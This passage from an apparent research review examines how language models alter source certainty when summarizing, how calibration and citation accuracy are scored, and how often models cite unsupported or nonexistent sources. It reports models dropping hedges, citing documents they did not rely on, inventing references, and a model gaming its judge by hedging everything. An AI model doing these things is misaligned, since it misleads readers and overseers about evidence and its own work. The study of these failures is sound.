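| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |

Asking for accuracy increased overgeneralization in every model here except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Across the whole study, it multiplied the odds of a generalized conclusion by 1.90 (95 percent confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). The step-by-step prompt had no significant overall effect.

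Peters and Chin-Yee speculate that this resembles "ironic rebound" in people, who think of a pink elephant more when they try not to, but they say the idea is untested. A more ordinary explanation may be that the prompt produced longer summaries, which have more chances to include a general statement. Another is that the prompt doesn't mention scope, so a model could broaden a finding without stating anything that looks inaccurate.

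Belem and colleagues added three instructions to their prompts, one after another: preserve the meaning of the original, do not hallucinate, and preserve the original's degree of certainty. With all three, the average rate of changed certainty fell from 50.6 to 40.1 percent for paraphrases and from 64.3 to 41.9 percent for news rewrites. The first two instructions reduced increases and decreases in certainty by about the same proportion, and only the third made them nearly equally common.

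The share of paraphrases that increased certainty fell from 26.7 to 19.4 percent, while the share that decreased it fell only from about 24 to 21 percent. The average shift in certainty might then be close to zero, but two in five paraphrases still had the wrong level. Suppose a model changes "Drug X may reduce relapse" to "Drug X reduces relapse", and "Drug X damages the liver" to "Drug X may damage the liver". These changes cancel out in an average, but a patient who reads both sentences will overrate the benefit and underrate the harm, and a patient who reads only one will make one of those errors.

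The judge probably flagged some of the remaining changes by mistake, but too few to account for 40 percent. Du and colleagues gave a similar instruction for clinical notes, which also helped but did not solve the problem.

General requests for accuracy can lead recent GPT models to add unsupported qualifications. Liao and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra added about 80 percent as many when asked to make a paragraph scientifically accurate as when asked to make it hold up under review. It added fewer when asked to state each claim as strongly as the evidence warranted, but still far more than when asked only to polish the paragraph. None of the twelve models added any when asked only to polish.

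Asking a model to check claims encourages it to change them. When a summary should match its source, it seems better to ask explicitly for the source's level of certainty and check the science in a separate step. No study covered here has directly compared the two approaches.

### Labelled fields

Instead of asking a model to respect hedges, a developer can change how the source text records them. Kwon tested this with 60 invented claims on subjects such as office projects, medicine and news. Each claim appeared in two forms with the same information. In the labelled form, a note about Drug X would read:

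> Drug X reduces relapse
>
> SOURCE: the Lindqvist group
>
> CERTAINTY: low

In the bracketed form, it would read "Drug X reduces relapse (per the Lindqvist group; low certainty)".

A Claude model compressed each note along with seven unrelated ones to 25 or 12 words in total, three times at each limit. In a separate call, the same model judged from the compressed text alone whether the claim was presented as established, presented as qualified, or left out. The table shows how often compression preserved the claim's standing.

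| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled fields | 30.3% | 56.1% |
| Brackets | 14.4% | 40.8% |
| Difference in points (95% interval) | 15.8 (10.8 to 20.6) | 15.3 (8.9 to 21.9) |
| Claims that did better with fields | 37 | 30 |
| Claims that did better with brackets | 2 | 8 |

At the 25-word limit, Haiku stored 28 percent of the bracketed claims as bare facts, compared with 11 percent of the labelled ones. It omitted roughly half of the claims in each form.

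Kwon then wrote 60 new claims and published a prediction before testing them on Haiku. Using fields instead of brackets gave a gain of 15.6 points, with 38 claims doing better in fields and one in brackets. The first result is therefore unlikely to have come from choosing convenient examples. Fields are still only a partial remedy, because Haiku lost the standing of about 70 percent of the labelled claims at these limits.

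The labelled form differs from the bracketed one in several ways. To separate the effects of these differences, Kwon tested four more versions of each note and compared pairs that differed mainly in one respect.

| Change to the note | Haiku 4.5, points | Sonnet 4.5, points |
|---|---|---|
| Adding labels to separate lines | +9.7 | +12.8 |
| Removing the brackets | +6.7 | +12.8 |
| Using full sentences instead of short phrases | +12.5 | +0.6 |
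| Using separate lines, without brackets or labels | +6.1 | +2.5 |
| Adding an irrelevant sentence after the brackets | +0.8 | −10.3 |

Labels helped both models significantly, but extra length did not help either one. Full sentences made the largest difference for Haiku and almost none for Sonnet, so testing only one model would have led to the wrong general explanation. A note in full sentences ("This came from the Lindqvist group. It is low-certainty.") did about as well as labelled fields on both models, although the study was too small to show that they were equivalent.

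The results depend partly on the scoring method. When Kwon rescored the notes with FACTWASH, the word-list tool, fields still did better than brackets on both models, but the separate effect of labels disappeared (−1.1 and +0.3 points). The tool doesn't recognize an entry such as "CERTAINTY: hedged", so it would miss much of what labels preserve. Rescoring also reversed the apparent harm from extra length on Sonnet, so Kwon claims only that padding doesn't help.

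Kwon lists nine claims that earlier drafts made and the final paper withdraws, including three that had been the basis of its title. One was that fields helped only some model families. That finding came from ten claims about office work, on which both models gained just 3.7 points. Another was that brackets fail because of their grammar, which the tests on Sonnet didn't support. Kwon also found an error in the program that read the judge's replies. The error counted some of the clearest cases of preserved doubt as losses and more than doubled the apparent benefit of fields in an early version. The list makes the remaining results easier to trust, but it also shows how easily such small tests can mislead.

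One person wrote the claims, ran the experiment and supplied the only human labels, which agreed with the judge on 43 of 50 notes. Both models and the judges came from Anthropic. The benefit was small at looser word limits. Each note had room for only one source, so fields also did poorly when sources disagreed, such as when a sales team and an account plan named different offices.

Kwon also did not test the usual form of hedging in scientific and medical text, "Drug X may reduce relapse", in which the hedge is part of the verb. In every version tested, the claim was a flat statement and the doubt appeared next to it. A developer could keep both the hedge and the label, so that one would remain if the other were lost, but this combination needs its own test.

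### Checking each rewrite

A separate certainty field also makes some checks easy to automate. Kwon describes a program that compares a labelled note with its source using three rules. If the source contains a hedge, the certainty field must not be "asserted". If the source names a speaker, the source field must be filled in, and if it gives a date, so must the date field. The program can't detect every wrong entry, and it still relies on word lists to find hedges.

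Detecting missing qualifiers doesn't guarantee a lasting repair. In a pilot with ten notes, Kwon had a program flag missing qualifiers and asked the model to restore them. The model changed eight notes, using 23.4 percent more input tokens, but the final stored memories were no better. The model had usually put the missing information in brackets, and the next round of compression removed it again, so a check has to examine the final text.

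Belem and colleagues propose generating several rewrites and using a checker to reject those that change the source's certainty, but they have not tested this. If a model preserved the source's certainty in 60 percent of its attempts, and the attempts were independent, at least one of four would be right about 97 percent of the time. In practice, a model may repeat the same mistake on a given sentence, and the checker must also identify the good version. Their pairwise judge is a reasonable candidate for the checker, although its false alarms would exclude some faithful rewrites.

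### Training for preserved certainty

Belem and colleagues also propose training models on rewrites that preserve certainty, or penalizing those that change it. This too is untested in their work. The method already exists for factual accuracy. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026) trains models on pairs of summaries with labels that show which one is more consistent with the source. It uses direct preference optimization, which adjusts the model to increase

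log σ(β(f(x, y₊) − f(x, y₋))).

Here x is the source, y₊ is the better summary and y₋ is the worse one. The function f gives the log probability that the model assigns to a summary, β is a constant that scales the difference, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. The value rises as the better summary becomes more probable relative to the worse one.

To apply this to certainty, developers would need pairs of summaries that differ in their hedging. For the source "Drug X may reduce relapse", the better summary would keep "may" and the worse one would drop it. They would also need pairs in which the source makes a firm claim and the worse summary adds a hedge. Otherwise the model could learn to hedge everything, much as the image model did when its judge favoured cautious wording.

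The labels would have to come from comparing both summaries with the source, because a rater who sees only the summaries can't tell which has the right level of doubt. The training in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* would not make this comparison, because it matches hedges to the model's own confidence.

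## Calibration: whether a summary's confidence can be relied on

A summary involves three levels of confidence: the source's, the one the summary expresses, and the reader's after reading it. Suppose the Lindqvist group publishes a review that calls each of ten claims "likely" and defines that as a 70 percent chance. Seven of the claims turn out to be true, so the group's confidence was right.

A summary that drops "likely" misstates the group's confidence, though a reader who routinely discounts such summaries might still settle near 70 percent. If the summary keeps the word and a reader takes it to mean 90 percent, only the reader is wrong. If only three of the ten claims had been true, the group would have been overconfident, but a summary that kept "likely" would still have reported the group's confidence correctly.

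The CIA has published results from a questionnaire that asked what percentage each of 41 expressions of probability meant. Policy offices consistently gave lower figures than intelligence analysts did, so even careful analysts could leave policymakers less confident than the analysts intended.

### Scoring stated confidence

The Brier score measures how far stated probabilities are from what happened. For each claim, take the stated probability p and the outcome y, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. The score is the average squared difference:

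Brier score = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)².

A lower score is better. When the review gives all ten claims 70 percent, each of the seven true ones adds (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 and each of the three false ones adds (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49, for a total of 2.1 and an average of 0.21. A summary that states all ten as facts in effect gives them 100 percent, so the true claims add nothing and the false ones add 1 each, for an average of 0.30.

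The logarithmic score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. It penalizes confident errors much more heavily. The table shows both scores for ten claims, seven of which are true.

| Confidence stated for every claim | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| 95% | 0.27 | 0.93 |
| 100% | 0.30 | infinite |

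Both scores are lowest at 70 percent, the true rate. They are proper scoring rules, meaning that a forecaster can't improve the expected score by stating a probability other than the one they believe. On the Brier score, stating every claim as certain does worse than giving every claim a 50 percent probability. On the logarithmic score, one false claim stated with complete certainty makes the average infinite. Readers may not take "Drug X reduces relapse" as completely certain, though, and the 95 percent row is probably closer to how many of them would read it.

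A summary can also lose information while staying calibrated. Suppose a review assigns a probability of 90 percent to ten claims and 50 percent to ten others, and nine of the first group and five of the second are true. Its Brier score is 0.17. A summary that calls all twenty "likely, about 70 percent" is still perfectly calibrated, since fourteen are true, but its score worsens to 0.21 because it no longer separates the stronger claims from the weaker ones.

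### What "likely" means

Most sources express probability in words, and some institutions define those words. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out a scale for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for governments. *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence better known as ICD 203, sets out another for US intelligence agencies.

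| IPCC term | IPCC range | ICD 203 term | ICD 203 range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | Almost certain | 95–99% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | Very likely | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | Likely | 55–80% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | Almost no chance | 1–5% |

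The IPCC's ranges overlap and have deliberately fuzzy boundaries, so an outcome with a 97 percent chance is both "likely" and "very likely". On the ICD 203 scale, the only term that applies is "almost certain". An outcome with a 60 percent chance is "likely" in an intelligence report and "about as likely as not" in a climate report.

Suppose a climate assessment and an intelligence assessment both call a drought likely, and a summary reports that "both sources consider a drought likely". "Likely" could stand for 97 percent in the first and 58 percent in the second, but the summary makes them sound as if they agree. The IPCC's "likely" overlaps three ICD 203 terms, so converting everything to one scale doesn't solve this. A summary could instead keep the range next to the word, as in "likely (66 to 100 percent)".

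The word "probably" is similarly ambiguous. ICD 203 treats it as a synonym for "likely", but in the GRADE wording for medical reviews it marks moderate-certainty evidence, which isn't a probability. The IPCC and ODNI both separate probability from confidence. The IPCC bases its "confidence" levels on the quality of the evidence and the agreement behind a finding, and Mastrandrea and colleagues warn against reading them as probabilities. ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. A model that shortens "An attack is likely. We have low confidence in this judgment" will tend to merge the sentences or drop the second one, so readers may not be able to tell a moderate chance from thin evidence.

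Congress demanded clearer statements of uncertainty in 2004, after the September 11 attacks and the flawed 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programs. According to the National Intelligence University, that estimate didn't explain its confidence language. The ICD 203 framework defines "likely" as 55 to 80 percent, but a former analyst writing in The Cipher Brief recalls that only a tiny share of the assessments they worked on used the framework, so "likely" in an intelligence report may not have that meaning.

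Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, showed hedged answers to native speakers of seven languages and asked for the lowest and highest confidence the AI seemed to have. The average range was 22 to 29 percentage points wide, depending on the language. Japanese speakers gave lower figures for the most confident expressions than speakers of most other languages did. Each language had only seven to ten usable annotators. A model had also written the expressions separately in each language, so some of the differences between languages may come from the expressions themselves.

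### Whether models' words track their confidence

A model could use "perhaps" in its own way and still be informative if it always used the word at about the same level of confidence. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models for this consistency on 11 sets of questions. To estimate a model's internal confidence in a sentence, they had it answer the same question several more times and counted how many of the new answers did not contradict the sentence. For each hedge, they averaged this figure over all the sentences that contained it.

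The average confidence associated with a hedge predicted the model's confidence fairly well on new questions of the same kind, with typical errors of 8 to 16 percentage points. On other sets of questions, the errors were 12 to 29 points. The averages for different hedges were also close together, so a model's choice of "possibly" over "probably" revealed little about its confidence. Most models ranked their hedges in a similar order across tasks, but much of that similarity came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. When Liu and Cohan left out unhedged sentences, the rank correlation for Qwen3-32B fell from 0.88 to 0.27. The models were asked for short answers with at most one hedge per sentence, which is simpler than most summaries.

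Terranova and colleagues compared several ways of measuring confidence in 23 open models. On multiple-choice questions, the probabilities the models computed for each option were the best calibrated, followed by agreement among repeated answers, then hedges, and finally percentages the models wrote out. When the models wrote free answers, however, hedges did better than the probabilities of the generated words.

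In both studies, the models reported confidence in their own answers. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) had nine models report the uncertainty of a simulated forecasting system, which is closer to what a summary does. The system produced 100 estimates of the probability of an event, such as a flood or an allergic reaction. The models chose one of the IPCC's seven terms for how likely the event was, and one of seven other terms, from "completely certain" to "completely uncertain", for how much the estimates could be trusted.

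The main score ran from 0 to 1 and measured whether stronger words went with higher values, with a penalty for terms that a model never used. GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 for likelihood and always gave the same answer to the same prompt. For uncertainty it scored 0.37, and no model exceeded 0.40. Giving the models exact figures for the most probable value and the amount of evidence, instead of raw estimates, did not help any of them. The models therefore seem to struggle with choosing the words rather than with doing the statistics.

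The uncertainty test may have been too harsh. Near the middle of the probability scale, the standard deviation of the simulated estimates ranged only from about 7 percentage points to under 2, so "somewhat certain" could reasonably describe most of them. GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57 when the team scored the answers against the variance of the estimates. The likelihood result is more useful for summaries because it shows that at least one model could turn supplied probabilities into words in a consistent order, while most of the smaller models could not.

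### Judging a text by its readers' forecasts

Checking hedges one at a time gets difficult in a long text, where a caveat in one paragraph can affect a claim in another. Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, instead score readers' forecasts. A reader sees a passage written by a model, then gives a probability for each possible answer to a related question. The model is linguistically calibrated if its readers' forecasts are calibrated. For example, when readers of its clinical notes give diagnoses a 60 percent probability, those diagnoses should be right 60 percent of the time.

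To measure calibration, the team sorted forecasts into bins by the probability the reader assigned to the top answer. If the top answers in a bin had an average probability of 80 percent but 60 percent of them were right, that bin had a gap of 20 points. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of forecasts in each bin.

Band and colleagues also trained Llama 2 7B toward this goal. Llama first wrote many paragraphs on the same topic, and another model merged them into one, with confidence statements based on how often each claim had appeared. The team then trained Llama to write paragraphs like the merged ones. In a second stage, a simulated reader used each new paragraph to answer a question, and Llama's reward was the logarithm of the probability the reader assigned to the correct answer. The team did not use the logarithmic score for its evaluation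 because readers sometimes assigned the correct answer a probability of zero.

The trained model produced much better calibrated forecasts than a version trained only for factual accuracy, and was at least as accurate. This held for human readers of trivia passages and for simulated readers of science and biomedical ones. The improvement extended to biographies, which were not part of the training. In one biography, the model gave 75 percent confidence to a claim about which Formula 1 teams an engineer had designed for. But the experimenters told readers to ignore what they already knew, so the results are weak evidence about experts, who would weigh a passage against their own knowledge.

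### Training models to state their confidence

Developers often train models by rewarding correct answers. As *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) explains, this encourages a model to guess when it is unsure, because a wrong guess costs no more than admitting ignorance. One remedy is to ask for a confidence level with each answer and subtract a scoring penalty from the reward. *RL-ARC* (2026) uses the Brier score for this:

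reward = correctness − (confidence − correctness)²,

where correctness is 1 or 0. A model that is right 70 percent of the time earns 0.70 − 0.21 = 0.49 on average if it states 70 percent, and 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40 if it always claims certainty. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) tested several such penalties on 965 forecasting questions. All of them improved on the original model's Brier score and calibration. Training on the logarithmic score gave the lowest calibration error, and training on the Brier score gave the best Brier score.

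A single confidence level doesn't suit a long text that mixes firm and doubtful claims. In *Think Through Uncertainty*, Liu and Wang (2026) therefore train models to attach a confidence level to each claim, which also lets the models leave out low-confidence claims. This may be useful in an answer, but in a summary it could remove the source's most tentative findings.

Other methods aim to match a model's stated confidence to its internal confidence instead of to the truth. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) measures uncertainty through repeated sampling, calibrates that measure, and rewards the model for stating uncertainty that matches it. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) has a model give each sentence a confidence score, then compares the score with how consistently the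 model answers the same question. The model also predicts how well its scores will match that consistency, and training gives extra weight to good answers for which the prediction was accurate. A second model then turns the scores into hedges.

On the team's own measure, where 1 is a perfect match, this training raised Llama 3.1 8B from 0.60 to 0.82 and Qwen3-8B from 0.54 to 0.83. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had not received the training, scored 0.61 and 0.70 even with a prompt designed to help. The gains extended to ten sets of questions, although the models were trained on only one.

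Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, edit a model's answers without changing the model. Their system estimates how confident an answer would sound to readers, using models in place of human evaluators. It then corrects that estimate using past answers known to be right or wrong, looks up hedges that convey the corrected level of confidence, and has a model rewrite the answer with them. Calibration improved by up to 58 percent on familiar kinds of questions.

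### Why a calibrated model can misreport its source

None of these training methods rewards a model for preserving the uncertainty expressed in a source. Suppose a trial report says that Drug X "may" work, but the model has good reason to be 90 percent sure that it does. A system that edits hedges to match the chance that a claim is right would change "may" to something like "very likely", and so misreport the trial.

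The misreport can even get the better Brier score. If nine of the Lindqvist group's ten "likely" claims had been true, a summary that kept the group's 70 percent would score 0.13, and one that stated all ten as facts would score a better 0.10. The group would have been underconfident, so removing its hedges would have made the summary more accurate by accident.

Training on internal consistency has a different weakness. If a model summarizes the passage ten times and drops the "may" every time, writing "Drug X reduces relapse", the summaries agree completely. The method would then count the model as highly confident and the flat statement as a good match for that confidence. Even if some of the ten summaries kept "may", they wouldn't contradict the flat version.

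A summary can report both levels of confidence if it attributes them: "The 2024 trial found weak evidence that Drug X may reduce relapse, and later trials support this." Linguistic calibration could also work for summaries if the questions were about the source. Readers would forecast how certain the Lindqvist group was, rather than whether Drug X reduces relapse, and their forecasts would be checked against the original passage. Band and colleagues did not test this.

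### Conformal summarization

Another approach gives a statistical guarantee about what a summary keeps. *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* (Kuwahara, Lin and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) applies conformal prediction, which uses labelled examples to set a threshold with a known error rate. The summaries consist of sentences copied from the source.

The user first chooses two targets, for example that at least 80 percent of summaries should each keep at least 80 percent of the important sentences. The method then has four steps:

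1. People or a program mark the important sentences in a calibration set, here 100 documents.
2. A model scores every sentence in those documents for importance, from 0 to 1.
3. For each document, a program finds the highest cutoff that would keep enough important sentences. If a document's five important sentences score 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.2, keeping four of them requires a cutoff of 0.5 or lower.
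4. The program sorts the 100 cutoffs and takes the 20th lowest. In a new document, it keeps every sentence that scores at least that much.

The new document's own cutoff is unknown, but if the document comes from the same mix as the calibration set, its cutoff is equally likely to fall in any of the 101 positions among the 100 calibration cutoffs. The chance that it falls below the 20th lowest is 20 in 101, so the summary keeps enough important sentences about 80.2 percent of the time. This holds even if the model scores sentences badly, although the summaries will then be longer.

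The summaries can still be long. With these targets and Gemini 2.5 Flash as the scorer, the method removed 37 percent of the sentences in transcripts of company earnings calls, where only about 10 percent were important. The guarantee also holds on average over documents, so it can fail more often for one type of document in the mix. If the threshold was set on earnings calls, the guarantee does not apply to hospital notes.

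Like other extractive methods, this one preserves hedges inside the sentences it keeps but can drop a caveat that has its own sentence. The guarantee covers such a caveat only if someone marked it as important. Even then, a summary can meet the 80 percent target by keeping four bold findings and dropping the one caveat that the evidence is weak. The guarantee also doesn't cover whether the source's confidence was justified or how a reader will interpret it.

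Rewriting the selected sentences into smoother prose removes the guarantee. Kuwahara and colleagues tried this on earnings calls, having GPT-4o mini rewrite the sentences with instructions to keep all the information. The rewritten summaries met the target less often than the copied sentences did, but much more often than summaries the model wrote directly from the transcripts. Only 55 to 70 percent of those direct summaries met it. GPT-4o mini also judged whether the important content had survived, and the team did not separately check whether hedges had.

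Because the method works with any stretch of text, developers could adapt it to protect caveats by treating a finding and its caveats as one unit that the program keeps or removes together. They could also mark every caveat as important and set the target at 100 percent of important sentences, but the summaries would be longer and one in five could still miss something.

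## Citation accuracy: how it is scored and what the benchmarks find

A reader who doubts that a summary's confidence is justified can check its source, but only if the summary cites a real document that supports the sentence. Most current tests of citation accuracy build on a definition from 2021 and a pair of automatic scores from 2023.

### The "according to" test

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) defines when a sentence is attributable to identified sources. The system must supply the sentence, s, and specific parts, P, of a collection, such as one paragraph of Wikipedia. The sentence is attributable if an ordinary hearer would agree that "According to P, s". Evaluators choose how confident the hearer must be.

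The sentence must also make sense on its own. In the paper's example, a chatbot discussing George Harrison's first solo album answers a question with "he was 25 years old". Evaluators expand this into a full statement about Harrison's age when the album came out. A paragraph giving his date of birth and the album's release date supports that statement, although the hearer has to do the subtraction.

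For the invented trial, the sentence "According to the Lindqvist group, Drug X may reduce relapse" passes. The same sentence without "may" should fail, as it would under a strict entailment check. The test doesn't assess the quality of the source, which Rashkin and colleagues leave to other measures.

### Citation recall and precision

*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduced ALCE, a benchmark that uses an entailment model instead of a human judge. ALCE gives a system a question and a large collection of 100-word passages. The system writes an answer in which each sentence can cite up to three passages.

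Let C be the set of passages that a sentence s cites. Let φ(text, s) be 1 if the entailment model judges that the text supports s, and 0 otherwise. The scores are:

- Citation recall, for each sentence, is 1 if C is not empty and φ(all passages in C joined together, s) = 1. Otherwise it is 0. The answer's score is the average over its sentences.
- Citation precision, for each citation c, is 1 if the sentence has a recall of 1 and c is not "irrelevant". Otherwise it is 0. A citation is irrelevant if φ(c, s) = 0 and φ(C without c, s) = 1, meaning that it doesn't support the sentence alone and the other citations support the sentence without it. The answer's score is the average over its citations.

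Suppose the sentence is "Drug X may reduce relapse in adults with recurrent depression", and it cites passage A, from the trial report, and passage B, about how common depression is. Together the passages support the sentence, so recall is 1. A supports the sentence alone, so it scores 1 for precision. B scores 0 because it doesn't support the sentence alone and A is enough without it. Precision is the average of the two scores, one half. The table shows how other combinations would score.

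| What the citations do | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| A supports the sentence, B adds nothing | 1 | 1/2 |
| A and B each support the whole sentence | 1 | 1 |
| A and B each support a different half | 1 | 1 |
| A supports half, B adds nothing | 0 | 0 |
| No citation | 0 | nothing to score |

In the fourth row, the formula penalizes A even though A supports part of the sentence. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their formula overlooks partial support. *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) scored the same answers with ALCE's precision formula and a revised one, and the revised scores were about 9 to 33 points higher. The entailment model also makes mistakes, agreeing with human labels 85 percent of the time on recall and 78 percent on precision.

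In 2023, about half of the answers that ChatGPT and GPT-4 gave to open-ended "how" and "why" questions were not fully supported by their citations. Those models are obsolete, but later benchmarks still score citations by precision and recall, though they don't always define them the same way. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (Chaganti, 2026) defines precision as the share of cited papers that appear on a list of correct ones, and recall as the share of that list that the answer cites. An answer that cited exactly the papers on the list would score perfectly on both, even if it misreported all of them.

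### Four ways a citation can fail

A citation for "Drug X reduces relapse" could fail in four ways:

- The source doesn't exist. The model has made up a 2023 paper by the Lindqvist group.
- The link is dead. The report existed, but its address now returns an error.
- The source is off the subject. The link opens a page about a different drug.
- The source is real and on the subject but doesn't support the claim. The link opens the trial report, which has "may reduce".

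A program can check whether a paper exists by searching a database, and whether a link works by opening it. Detecting the other two failures requires a person or a model to read the page. The last is the hardest for readers to notice, because the citation looks right until they find the passage.

### Citations the model did not rely on

A citation can pass all of these checks and still give a false picture of where the answer came from. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful only if the document also influenced what the model wrote. ("RAG" is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system finds documents and gives them to the model along with the question.)

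The paper's example is the question "What is the capital of Germany?" A model that already knows the answer might write "Berlin" from memory, then cite whichever document mentions Berlin. The citation is correct by luck if that document states that Berlin is the capital, and wrong if it only praises the city's nightlife. The paper calls answering from memory first and then finding a citation post-rationalization, and estimates that it affected up to 57 percent of citations in its experiment.

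Some systems are designed to write the answer first and search for sources afterwards. Gao and colleagues tried a version of this with ChatGPT, attaching the best-matching passage to each sentence it had written without sources. On one set of questions, citation recall was 27 percent, compared with 74 percent when the model was given the passages before writing.

A reader who checks the cited passage is not misled if it supports the sentence. The risk is greater when few readers can check the source, as with a long legal judgment, because they may assume that the model based its answer on the document when it did not. A model could also write "reduces" from memory and then cite the 2024 trial report, which uses only "may".

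### References that do not exist

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, write that commercially deployed models have citation hallucination rates of 11 to 57 percent. They cite *CiteAudit* (Yuan, Shi and colleagues, 2026) for this range, but the current version of that paper does not contain it. *CiteAudit* tests programs that detect bad references and does not measure how often models produce them.

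The probable origin is Naser (2026), *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, which reports hallucination rates from 11.4 to 56.8 percent for ten commercially deployed models. (The upper figure is unrelated to the 57 percent for post-rationalization.) Naser asked the models, which had no search tool, for references in four fields and used a program to compare 69,557 references with three databases. Each reference received a score out of 100, with 60 points for the similarity of the title, 20 for the authors and 20 for the year. References scoring below 80 counted as hallucinated.

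A reference with the right authors and year but only 60 percent title similarity would score 36 + 20 + 20 = 76 and count as hallucinated, although the paper probably exists. Naser therefore also gives rates for a cutoff of 65. The table shows some of these rates.

| Model | Hallucinated, cutoff 80 | Hallucinated, cutoff 65 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 11.4% | 9.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 28.9% | 14.0% |
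| Llama 4 Maverick | 33.5% | 11.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.3% | 16.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 47.2% | 23.8% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 48.8% | 19.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.8% | 22.8% |

The lower cutoff gives a better estimate of how many references have no real counterpart. A model with web search checked 75 references that had scored between 65 and 79 and found that 71 were real. Only 6 percent of the references that failed the stricter test resembled nothing in the databases. Most failures were therefore garbled versions of real papers, and "9 to 24 percent" would be a fairer summary than "11 to 57 percent". Garbled references still waste readers' time and may credit the wrong people.

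Newer models weren't always better. The rate fell sharply from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5-mini but rose from Claude Haiku 3.5 to Haiku 4.5 at both cutoffs. All ten models did worse when asked for recent papers than for foundational ones, probably because recent papers appear less often in training text. Agreement between models was a useful sign that a reference was real. Database records matched 95.6 percent of the titles that at least three models gave, compared with 16.5 percent of those that only one model gave.

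*GhostCite* (2026) found an even wider range across 13 models, from 14 percent invalid references for DeepSeek to 95 percent for Hunyuan. Turning on web search had no consistent effect. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) also found that models still invent references when they can search.

Some of these references get published. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) describes one search that found nearly 300 published papers, most of them from 2025, with at least one such reference. These counts need careful interpretation because programs that extract references from a PDF can lose spaces or pick up pieces of a table. According to *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026), the damaged text then looks just like an invented reference.

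Detectors of faulty references vary in accuracy. Yuan and colleagues tested several on 2,500 references they had deliberately corrupted and 467 faulty ones from real manuscripts, each set mixed with thousands of genuine references. GPT-5.2 caught 91 percent of the bad references in the constructed set without flagging any good ones, but in the real manuscripts it caught 78 percent and flagged nearly half of the good ones. The team's own system, which searches the web and then scholarly databases, caught every bad reference in both sets and wrongly flagged 3 to 5 percent of the good ones. This result probably overstates the system's accuracy, because the team labelled the references themselves with help from a similar web search. When they used exact text matching instead of a model to compare records, only 22.5 percent of the flagged references were actually bad, because real bibliographies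 are full of abbreviations and small typing errors.

### Working links and unsupported claims

Deep research systems search the web at length and write reports with citations. Invented sources are a smaller problem for these systems because they link to pages they have found. The main question is whether those pages support the text.

Onweller and colleagues tested 14 models on research questions from two existing benchmarks. A program split each report into sentences and paired each one with the links it cited. It then opened each link, and a model judge decided whether the page was about the same topic and whether it supported the specific facts. A claim failed the last check if the page contradicted it or did not mention it, or if the judge's verdict was uncertain. The table gives the percentage of citations that passed each check.

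| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7 | 95.7 | 76.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9 | 91.1 | 68.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3 | 92.3 | 58.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.2 | 89.8 | 58.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2 | 83.9 | 54.2 |
| Codex | 96.9 | 91.9 | 54.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.9 | 88.3 | 51.8 |
| Pixtral Large | 100.0 | 64.9 | 51.4 |
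| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1 | 80.7 | 48.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 93.7 | 47.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.7 | 82.9 | 45.2 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3 | 87.4 | 38.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8 | 60.6 | 34.3 |
| OSS-120B | 83.9 | 68.7 | 24.4 |

Nearly every link from the leading models worked, and most led to a relevant page, but for many models only about half of the citations supported the claim. A link to a page on the right topic is therefore weak evidence that the sentence citing it is accurate. Newer versions weren't reliably better on this measure. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 23 points below Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 scored 11 points below GPT-5.2. The three open models at the bottom on relevance (Pixtral Large, Llama 4 Maverick and OSS-120B) often failed to produce a cited report.

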